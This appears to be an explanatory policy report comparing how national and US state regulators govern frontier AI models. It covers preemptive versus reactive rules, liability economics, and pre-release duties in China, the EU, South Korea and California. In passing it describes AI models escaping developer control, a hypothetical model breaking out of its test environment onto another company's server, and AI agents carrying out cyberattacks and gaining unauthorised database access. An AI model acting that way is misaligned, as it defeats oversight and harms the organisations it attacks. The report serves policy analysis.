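# How national regulators differ in preemptive rules and disclosure duties for frontier AI

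## What frontier AI regulation covers and who the regulators are

Frontier AI regulation consists of the rules that governments apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. Almost all of it dates from after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Most other AI laws govern one use of AI, such as hiring software or chatbots for children, whereas frontier rules apply to the model itself, however customers use it. They do so because a single model could contribute to harm on a very large scale.

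### The models and the companies that build them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of current capability. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many jobs, such as drafting a letter, writing software and explaining a chemistry paper. Laws need a more precise definition, and each sets its own. California's SB 53, reproduced in the AI law archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), first defines a "foundation model" as one that is trained on a broad data set, produces a general kind of output and can adapt to a wide range of distinct tasks. A foundation model counts as a frontier model in California once its training compute exceeds a fixed threshold.

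Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) that a developer spends on training a model. A common rule of thumb puts it at six operations for every parameter, meaning an adjustable number inside the model, and every token, meaning a word or piece of a word in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or roughly 10^26, operations. This figure is the total number of operations, though writers often confuse it with operations per second. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification by the developer.

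Laws use this number because a developer can estimate it before training, while nobody can test a model for dangerous abilities until it exists. The number is only a rough proxy for capability.

Few companies are involved because training at this scale requires so much computing power. One modern AI chip performs on the order of 10^15 operations a second and would need about 3,000 years to reach 10^26. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice. Only a handful of firms have the computing resources, expertise and capital to do this, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine American, European and voluntary frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS. Most of these firms are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and most of the others are Chinese, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Regulators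 in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are therefore writing rules largely for companies headquartered elsewhere. The small number of firms also helps to explain why the rules resemble each other. CSIS points out that the same companies, and often the same academics and civil society groups, took part in drafting on both sides of the Atlantic.

### The harms that the laws address

The American state laws aim at rare and very large harms. SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also come about in one of the ways that the statute lists:

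- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user, which is what "loss of control" means in this field.

Large-scale harm does not by itself meet SB 53's definition. If a model gave thousands of people slightly wrong medical advice over several years, the total damage might exceed the threshold, but the definition would not cover it because there was no single incident and the harm did not arise in one of the ways the statute lists. The statute also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

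Loss of control is the newest addition to the American list of regulated risks. According to CSIS, it first appeared in SB 53, and lawmakers in Illinois and New York then added it to their own legislation. The European Union also covers societal risks such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. A company that sells its model in Europe must therefore examine more kinds of harm than one that operates only in the United States. China's rules for generative AI initially focused on the content that models show the public, including political content, and they don't treat frontier models as a separate category.

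### The forms a rule can take

Two documents can describe the same safety practice in nearly the same words but have completely different consequences for a company that ignores them, depending on their legal force.

A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds companies until the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. The executive fills in what the statute leaves open through implementing decrees and agency rules. South Korea's AI law relies on such a decree, and New York's gives rulemaking authority to a new state office (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Most of China's AI rules are administrative measures, which ministries issue without a vote in the legislature and which also bind companies. A US executive order directs federal agencies. It affects companies only where an existing statute lets an agency act, and the next president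 can cancel it.

A code of practice spells out how a company can meet a broadly worded duty. The EU's AI Act puts four main duties on developers of its top class of models (model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity) but leaves most of the details to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models. Signing the code is optional, but complying with the Act is mandatory, so Meta, which declined to sign in 2025, must comply by other means. Technical standards from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization are also voluntary until a law gives them some effect, which can be slight. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they approach incorporating standards into their safety plans, but it doesn't require them to follow any particular standard.

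Voluntary commitments have no legal force, so no authority can act when a company breaks them. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies have signed them. CSIS cites a public tracker that grades the signatories on whether they kept their commitments. Anthropic received a B–, and the other leading developers received a C or worse. The grades come from an outside group and are open to dispute.

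A safety framework is a developer's written plan for finding, measuring and reducing severe risks from its models. The major developers were already publishing these plans voluntarily, as the California legislature acknowledged in the preamble to SB 53. The statute now requires large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to write a plan, publish it and comply with it, and it forbids materially false statements about compliance. The company still chooses much of the plan's content, but it breaks the law if it doesn't follow the plan.

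Government access to models before release is similarly split between a voluntary framework and a proposed mandatory review. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to design a framework through which developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Developers can decline without penalty, and the order expressly does not authorize any mandatory licensing or preclearance. In November, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. If enacted, it would have the National Security Agency review the most powerful models for 30 days, with a possible extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Release would generally depend on carrying out the agency's recommendations.

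### The regulators

The European Union acts as one regulator in this field. Its AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states without national legislation. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The AI Office, within the European Commission, supervises those models for the whole Union. The heaviest duties apply to what the Act calls models with systemic risk.

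The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) still described the states on 2 December 2026 as moving ahead without comprehensive federal legislation. The main federal instrument is Executive Order 14409, under which the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on their cyber capabilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal evaluation institute, tests models before release under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The federal government also has binding powers from other fields of law. CSIS reports that in June 2026 the government issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing two models, Mythos and Fable.

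Because Congress has not legislated, individual states are regulators in their own right.

California enacted the first state statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

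New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The office in charge is Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state's attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

Illinois has approved SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. Its requirements resemble California's, and the main addition is an independent audit of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The law firm Crowell & Moring regards the California, New York and Illinois laws together as a de facto national standard for safety and incident reporting by the most advanced developers (*New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit*, 2026).

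How long the states keep this role depends on Congress, because federal law can displace state law. American lawyers call this preemption, but this report calls it federal override, because a "preemptive rule" in regulation means a duty that applies before any harm has occurred. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, Lori Trahan, published an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. Her Republican co-sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

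China regulates AI through the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the agency issued jointly with other ministries and which took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services that companies offer to the public in mainland China.

The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute and leaves AI to its existing sector regulators. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the developers' consent. The government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025.

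South Korea's AI Basic Act and its implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT is the lead regulator. The Act supports the AI industry and also imposes safety and transparency duties, so frontier models are only one of its subjects.

Japan passed its AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it took full effect that September. An AI Strategy Headquarters under the prime minister directs policy. The Act relies on cooperation and guidance and contains no fines.

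### From Bletchley to the end of 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe AI. Its compute threshold becomes the reference point for most of the later US state bills.
- 1–2 November 2023: The United Kingdom hosts the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the EU are among the signatories of its declaration on AI risks.
- September 2024: Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a much heavier California bill that included a duty to be able to shut models down. He then commissions the expert report on which SB 53 builds.
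- 20 January 2025: President Donald Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 on his first day in office.
- February 2025: The third summit in the series, in Paris, drops "safety" from its name and becomes the AI Action Summit.
- 1 July 2025: The US Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, which directs a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act in the same month.
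- 27 March 2026: Hochul signs the final version of the RAISE Act, now closer to California's law.
- April 2026: Anthropic restricts the release of Mythos, a model with a reported ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House considers a government review of such models before release and settles in June for the voluntary framework of Executive Order 14409.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win both houses of Congress. Their incoming committee chairs promise oversight of AI companies.

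CSIS concludes from its comparison that governments largely agree on how to govern a frontier model but disagree about which models and which harms to govern. They agree partly because they use the same terms, and their rules differ in the details. They differ on whether duties apply before harm occurs or the state acts only afterwards, and on which models and companies are covered. They also differ on what a company must publish, what it must file with an authority, and how soon it must report an incident. Other differences include whether anyone outside the company tests the model or audits the company's conduct, whether the officials who receive the results are trained to judge them, and who can punish a breach and how severely. The 2026 incidents with AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computer systems by themselves, tested several of these points in practice.

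## Preemptive and reactive rules, and the arguments for each

Preemptive rules apply before any harm has occurred, whereas reactive rules are powers or liabilities triggered by harm or an incident. A rule is preemptive if it requires a company to do something even when its model has never malfunctioned or hurt anyone.

### The forms that each kind takes

Suppose that a company is about to release a model that is very good at finding security holes in software. A preemptive rule could take one of four forms, from the most restrictive to the least:

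- prior approval, under which the company may not release the model until an authority agrees;
- required safety measures, under which the law names a precaution and the company must take it, but needs nobody's permission to go ahead;
- a duty to write and follow one's own plan, under which the company chooses its precautions and the law holds it to that choice;
- a duty to disclose, under which the company must publish or file certain information, such as test results, but may release the model whatever the results are.

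No American law requires prior approval of frontier models, although OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, according to CSIS. A government review falls short of approval if the reviewers cannot stop a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, criticised a plan then under discussion in Washington because officials would have seen new models early but would not necessarily have blocked any of them. SB 53 requires developers to follow their own plans and to make disclosures.

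Reactive rules give the state three tools. Liability makes a company pay for harm it caused. An investigation lets an authority demand documents and testimony about what went wrong. An emergency order requires the company to stop, for example by switching the model off. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used liability in November 2026 when he sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The same week, a panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended letting state officials order an emergency shutdown. Such an order would be reactive, but a duty to build the off switch in advance is preemptive.

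Incident reporting is harder to classify because an incident triggers the duty, but the report can help prevent later harm. Suppose a model under test leaves its isolated environment and logs in to another company's server. The developer stops it within an hour and nobody loses money, but the law requires a report within 15 days. The duty is reactive because a company without an incident has nothing to report. But the authority can use the report to warn other developers who use the same test setup before a more capable model does real damage. The duty also affects companies that have no incident, because they need to monitor their models to be able to report one. The labels "preemptive" and "reactive" therefore describe only when a rule starts to apply.

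### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

Liability can prevent harm too, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to avoid them. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) provides the standard framework for judging whether that reason is strong enough. It lists four factors that determine whether to make injurers pay afterwards or regulate their conduct beforehand.

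Whether preemptive rules or liability works better depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability lets the company choose its precautions, which is an advantage if the company understands the danger better than officials do. Frontier AI companies usually do, but a government may have information that no developer has, such as secret intelligence about a group trying to build a biological weapon.

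Another factor is whether the injurer can pay for the harm. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the possible harm exceeds its assets. Shavell also asked whether the injurer would face a suit at all. Victims may be unable to trace the harm to its source, or each may have lost too little to sue. If criminals use a model to plan a cyberattack, the victims may never learn which one.

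The last factor is administrative cost. In a later survey, *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) points out that liability costs money to run only if harm occurs, which saves money when harm is rare, whereas a regulator must pay its staff every year. This matters less than usual for frontier AI, because regulators would supervise only a few developers and the possible harms are very large.

Shavell concluded that society should control ordinary accident risks mainly through liability, but should directly constrain activities with significant hazards to health or the environment. Frontier AI resembles the second group because its possible harms are large and hard to trace. But its regulators lack the long accident records that regulators of chemicals or aircraft can draw on.

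Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put the reasoning into mathematics. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident given that spending, h the harm, y the company's assets and q the chance that victims sue. Society and the company then want to minimise different sums:

cost to society = x + p(x) × h

cost to the company = x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

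Here min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm, h, and the company's assets, y. The two sums match only if victims are certain to sue and the company can pay in full.

A hypothetical case shows how much they can differ. A model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, and a $50 million precaution would cut that chance to 0.2%. The developer has $2 billion in assets, and victims would certainly sue.

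| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $100 million | $20 million | $80 million |
| Company's expected liability | $20 million | $4 million | $16 million |

The precaution costs $50 million and would gain society $80 million, so it is worth taking. But the company would save only $16 million, so it declines. The company would need assets of at least $6.25 billion for the precaution to pay for itself. Even a company that could pay the whole $10 billion would decline if the chance of being sued were below 62.5%.

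A regulator could solve the problem by requiring the precaution. Shavell's 2005 survey describes another remedy, a tax equal to the expected harm. The company in the example would owe $100 million without the precaution and $20 million with it. It could afford either amount and would choose the precaution. To set the tax, however, the state would have to know the probability of harm in each case, and nobody can yet measure those probabilities for a frontier model.

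Regulation also has a weakness in the 1983 model, because the regulator cannot see how much harm each company might cause and so sets one standard to suit the average. Companies with safer products then spend too much on precautions, while those with more dangerous products spend too little. Shavell therefore found that regulation and liability usually work best together. The standard sets a minimum, which can be lower than it would be without liability, and the fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous companies to exceed it.

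Combining preemptive rules with liability stops helping when a company has so few assets, or is so unlikely to be sued, that liability adds nothing. For AI, whether liability helps therefore depends on the size of the harm. Alphabet could pay for a $10 billion accident, so liability would give it a strong reason to avoid one, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

### The case for acting early

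The argument for preemptive rules has three premises, and each is open to challenge.

Some harm may be irreversible. A pathogen cannot be recalled once it has spread, nor can a model that thousands of people have downloaded. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned, draws a lesson from the early internet. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program meant only to count connected machines. It copied itself out of his control and compromised 5–10% of those machines within a day. Researchers had warned about weak security since the 1970s, but policymakers responded to single incidents and did not fix the underlying design. By the time the internet had become commercial, the flaws were very hard to remove.

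Sceptics answer that almost any restriction looks justified if one imagines a large enough disaster. The California report acknowledges that experts disagree widely, with some expecting the worst risks to be decades away and others expecting societal-scale harm within months. But it argues that prediction also counts as evidence, since we can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because physics gives firm predictions about bombs, while the report itself says that AI evaluation still lacks scientific rigour. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a good reason for light precautions under uncertainty, but burdensome ones need more evidence.

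The second premise is that the developer sees the risk before anyone else, because it trains the model, tests it first and watches how customers use it. Companies in other industries have kept such knowledge to themselves. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future global warming with 63–83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections uncertain or speculative. The California report explicitly does not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

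If the developer knows most, however, Shavell's first factor suggests leaving the choice of precautions to the developer, because officials would probably prescribe the wrong ones. But a company with this knowledge will take adequate care only if it has to pay for the harm, and the company in the invented case doesn't. A disclosure duty offers a solution because it gives officials the developer's knowledge but leaves the choice of precautions to the developer. Developers' knowledge is also limited. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings of the test.

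Finally, supporters of early action hold that liability cannot cover the worst cases. The history of tobacco seems to contradict them, since courts can evidently make rich companies pay very large sums. In 1998 the four largest American cigarette companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, and they paid an estimated $200–240 billion over the first 25 years. Bonta's suit also shows that a state can go to court over AI agents without a new statute.

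The dates weaken this objection. Robust evidence that smoking causes lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the settlement came more than four decades later and could not undo the deaths. Bommasani and colleagues call litigation "inherently reactive and piecemeal". For example, a court convicted Morris, but the vulnerabilities he had used remained. Liability is thus a serious deterrent for harms that a company can pay for and a court can trace, and the argument for preemptive rules is strongest for other harms.

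### The case for waiting

People who would rather wait to regulate AI can accept that its risks are serious and still expect early rules to work badly.

Their first reason is that AI changes faster than legislation. Most progress had come from more training until late 2024 and early 2025, when developers made large gains through inference scaling, which means using more computing power while a model works on an answer. DeepSeek's R1 model also showed that developers could now build a model with a given level of performance using less computing power. A law based only on training compute would have begun to fail to cover capable models within months of its passage.

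Lawmakers can reduce this problem by letting an agency update the rules. The California report recommends procedures for revising a threshold and, if necessary, replacing the measure it is based on. However, updates make companies less certain about what the law will require next year. A duty to follow one's own plan also stays current longer than a fixed technical requirement because the developer can revise the plan, though it may do so in its own favour. Delaying rules can also lock in bad choices, as the internet's security flaws showed.

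A second reason is that thresholds can miss dangerous models. A small model trained on biological data might give more help with a pathogen than a huge general-purpose one, yet fall far below any training compute threshold. This is a good argument against relying on a single number, but if anything it supports a broader law rather than no rules for the largest models. Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds as imperfect but often necessary, because a law has to define whom it covers. The worry about small models is still partly sound, because officials who supervise only the largest developers may stop looking elsewhere.

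The third argument concerns competition. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year whatever a company's size, that is 0.05% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 10% for one that earns $50 million. A licensing system could favour established companies even more, since newcomers would have to wait for permission to compete with them. This is one reason to be cautious about OpenAI's early support for licences, whatever its motives were.

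Legislators usually protect newcomers by exempting smaller companies, and SB 53 exempts them from its heaviest duties. But such exemptions make the coverage problem worse, because a small company could build a dangerous specialised model, so legislators have to trade protecting newcomers against catching every dangerous model.

### Trust but verify

The arguments for preemptive and reactive rules both rest on guesses about risks that nobody has measured well. The International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led with 96 experts, calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Rules based on little evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared, or make it too late to act, if capabilities jump suddenly.

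Bommasani and colleagues respond to the dilemma with a middle position, "trust but verify". They recommend rules that generate evidence for lawmakers' later decisions. Developers, who have most of the expertise, first design their own precautions and publish what they do. Outside researchers test the developers' claims under legal protection, and employees can report problems without losing their jobs. Incident reports then reveal harms that testing missed. A legislature can use this evidence to tighten the rules only where the danger is real.

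Verification is essential to the scheme because companies may publicly contradict what their own research shows. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful while publicly insisting that the science was unsettled. If the law had only invited them to describe their safety work, they could have published something reassuring.

California adopted much of this approach. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented SB 53 as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures". A year later *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examined how to put it into practice. By then some of the evidence was available, as models had found and exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and had gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The report calls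 SB 53 a critical first step that should be followed by stronger evaluation, better information on serious incidents and a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over the work of designing its successors.

A weakness of this position is that it assumes smaller incidents will come before a catastrophe and that lawmakers will have time to learn from them. If the first serious incident is the catastrophe, documenting the risk would have helped little. Disclosure also does not automatically lead to regulation, because a legislature still has to pass the next law, often against the wishes of the companies that supplied the evidence.

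Verification also needs capable, independent people. Outside evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they examine, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The Carnegie report illustrates how small the field is. One of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, also co-led the 2025 California report and now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, is now at OpenAI. Both finished their work on the report before moving, so the moves don't prove bias, but readers may want to know about them when considering a proposal that gives developers so much discretion.

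### The political test: SB 1047

California had tried a stricter approach first. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, applied to models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have needed a written safety plan and the means for a full shutdown before they began training. They would also have had to submit their plans to the attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state body, the Board of Frontier Models, and placed duties on companies that supply computing power. It thus combined several preemptive duties with liability, much like the optimal policy in Shavell's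 model.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and that safety protocols must be adopted. His main objection was that the bill's threshold covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller models might prove equally or even more dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

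The point about smaller models is reasonable, but SB 53, which he signed exactly a year later, also uses a compute threshold. The complaint about settings fits the bill's purpose poorly, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous even if its developer sells it as a writing assistant.

Supporters thought Newsom had overstated the burden. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly required companies to have a policy, disclose it and then follow it. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, called the veto an "unnecessary and dangerous gamble" in a statement published by the California State Senate.

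SB 53 kept the safety plan and dropped the shutdown duty. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law and that it had lost safety and liability provisions. CSIS found no shutdown duty in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York, and concluded that the states had passed modest laws that mirror industry practice while the heaviest proposals failed. Up to mid-2026, then, preemptive rules could pass in American states if they let developers choose most of their own precautions.

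Newsom has since moved closer to the bill he vetoed. On 18 November 2026 he released his panel's recommendations, described in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under these, the state would write baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Developers would need a verified way to shut down their models. The state could also cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement, which goes beyond anything in SB 1047.

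"Trust but verify" predicts this kind of progression from disclosure to firmer rules as evidence builds up. But the immediate cause was a series of cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies, and it is unclear how much the disclosures under SB 53 contributed. The public may have been ready for firmer rules earlier. In a Carnegie survey in spring 2026, about three in four Californians said the government should require testing of advanced models. The panel's recommendations are not law, and legislators could not introduce bills to enact them until 7 December 2026.

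## What each country requires before a model is released

No government licenses frontier models the way medicines agencies license drugs. China comes closest: a company cannot lawfully open a chatbot to the Chinese public until the internet regulator accepts its filing. The European Union requires developers to test their models and reduce the risks, but the developers decide when to release. South Korea imposes a shorter version of the same duties, and the American states hold developers to safety plans the developers write themselves. Japan, the United Kingdom and the US federal government rely on cooperation, although in June 2026 a federal order led Anthropic to switch off two models for every customer.

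A hypothetical case makes the rules easier to compare. A developer has finished a general-purpose model large enough to fall under every law described here and wants to release it in a month. In the developer's own tests, the model wrote working attack code for the control systems of water treatment plants. The safeguards blocked 95% of such requests.

### China

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require a security assessment and a filing for any public generative AI service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capacity", meaning it could influence what people think or lead them to act together. Regulators read the phrase broadly, so it covers nearly every public chatbot. A company that uses a model only internally, or offers it only abroad, does not have to meet either requirement.

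To launch in China, the company in the example would go through these steps:

1. It checks samples of its training data, tests the model's answers and writes up the results.
2. It submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, along with its test questions and its list of blocked keywords. Officials can also question the model themselves.
3. The provincial office passes the file to the national regulator, and the company launches once it has a filing number.

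China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 has set out what to test since 1 November 2025. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks. It draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions it should answer, so a model that refuses everything fails. The standard is formally a recommendation, but regulators judge filings by it and companies treat it as binding.

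The 31 risks fall into five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations, infringements of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list concerns what the model shows its users and includes no test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, help build a biological weapon or evade human control. The invented model could therefore pass the assessment without anyone measuring its most dangerous ability.

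Chinese policy does address severe risks, but in documents with less force. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee and other bodies released in September 2025, covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance, so a company can launch a model without following it. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. Its new article commits the state to supporting AI research, improving ethical rules and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it adds no step that a developer must complete before release.

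China has the firmest control over release but uses it mainly to check content. That could change quickly, because the regulator already receives a file on each public service before launch and could start testing for cyberattack or weapons capabilities by revising the standard, without a new law.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act places four duties on the developer of a model with systemic risk:

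- It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do harmful things.
- It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at the level of the Union.
- It must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
- It must protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Developers of models that were on the market before the duties began in August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Article 55 leaves open how much testing is enough and how much risk is too much. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, turns the four duties into a procedure. A developer that has signed the Code proceeds as follows:

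1. It notifies the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the Act's threshold. Within four more weeks it completes a safety framework, and it then gives the AI Office an unredacted copy.
2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always examine four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.
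3. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe each risk is.
4. It compares the results with the risk levels defined in its framework and decides whether each risk is acceptable.
5. If a risk is not acceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or it holds the model back.
6. It sends the AI Office a model report with the results and its reasons for going ahead, at the latest when it releases the model. A developer acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report.

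In the invented case, the developer would have to explain in its report why safeguards that fail for one request in twenty are acceptable. An attacker who can try twenty times will probably succeed at least once, so the developer would have to point to other protections, such as limits on who can use the model or monitoring that catches repeated attempts. The AI Office can dispute the reasoning, but it may not receive the report until the day of release, and the developer doesn't need its approval to release the model.

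The developer thus makes the decision that a licensing authority would make elsewhere, using risk levels that it defined itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to intervene after that decision by requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" in which the company can offer commitments.

#### What signing the Code changes

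A signatory can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, but regulators do not have to start by assuming that it complies. Only harmonised European standards carry that "presumption of conformity". A signatory that skips one of the Code's steps has not automatically broken the law, but it would have to show that it met Article 55 in another way.

A company that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission suggested a gap analysis, in which the company compares its measures with the Code's and explains the differences. It also warned that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it can rely on the Code for its Article 55 duties but not for its copyright and transparency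 duties.

The Code therefore influences even the companies that rejected it. If the hypothetical developer had not signed the Code and had used its own method for estimating cyber risk, it could defend that method, but the Commission would probably begin by asking how it compared with the Code's. This arrangement lets the Commission update technical detail without amending the Act, but a non-signatory learns whether its alternative was adequate only after building its safety programme around it.

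### South Korea

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act requires the developer of an AI system above a compute threshold to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. The developer must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The implementing decree sets the threshold and adds further conditions, so these requirements apply only to the most advanced systems.

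The developer of the water-plant model would have to assess and reduce the cyber risk before launch, because its duty covers the system's whole life. Unlike a signatory of the EU Code, it would not have to show that the remaining risk was within an acceptable level defined in advance. It would not need the ministry's consent to launch, but the ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it.

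The Act sets separate duties for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care, energy and hiring. These duties depend on how a company uses the system, so they can apply to a hospital's diagnostic tool even if it is far too small to count as a frontier model.

### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 holds a large developer to its own published safety framework, as a committee analysis from the California Assembly explains. The framework must describe, among other things:

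- how the developer decides that a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk;
- which safeguards it applies, and how it reviews them before deciding to deploy the model;
- how it prevents theft of the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned;
- how it manages risks from using the model inside the company.

How tightly this binds the company depends on the framework's wording. Suppose the company promised in its framework not to release a model with serious cyberattack abilities unless the safeguards blocked 99% of harmful requests. Releasing the water-plant model at 95% would then break the law. If the company promised only to "consider the effectiveness of safeguards", the same release would be lawful as long as the company did so.

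The rule largely holds a developer to whatever standard it has chosen, which gives a cautious company a reason to write its framework vaguely. A developer can also change its framework. It must publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, so it could lower a figure in it from 99% to 95% shortly before a release and explain the change afterwards. Publicity makes this embarrassing, and the ban on materially false statements makes it risky to conceal.

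SB 53 gives no California official the power to delay a model's release. The attorney general can seek a civil penalty for noncompliance, according to the bill's legislative digest.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a vague safety plan would not have satisfied that rule. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach and requires developers to publish a framework and obey it.

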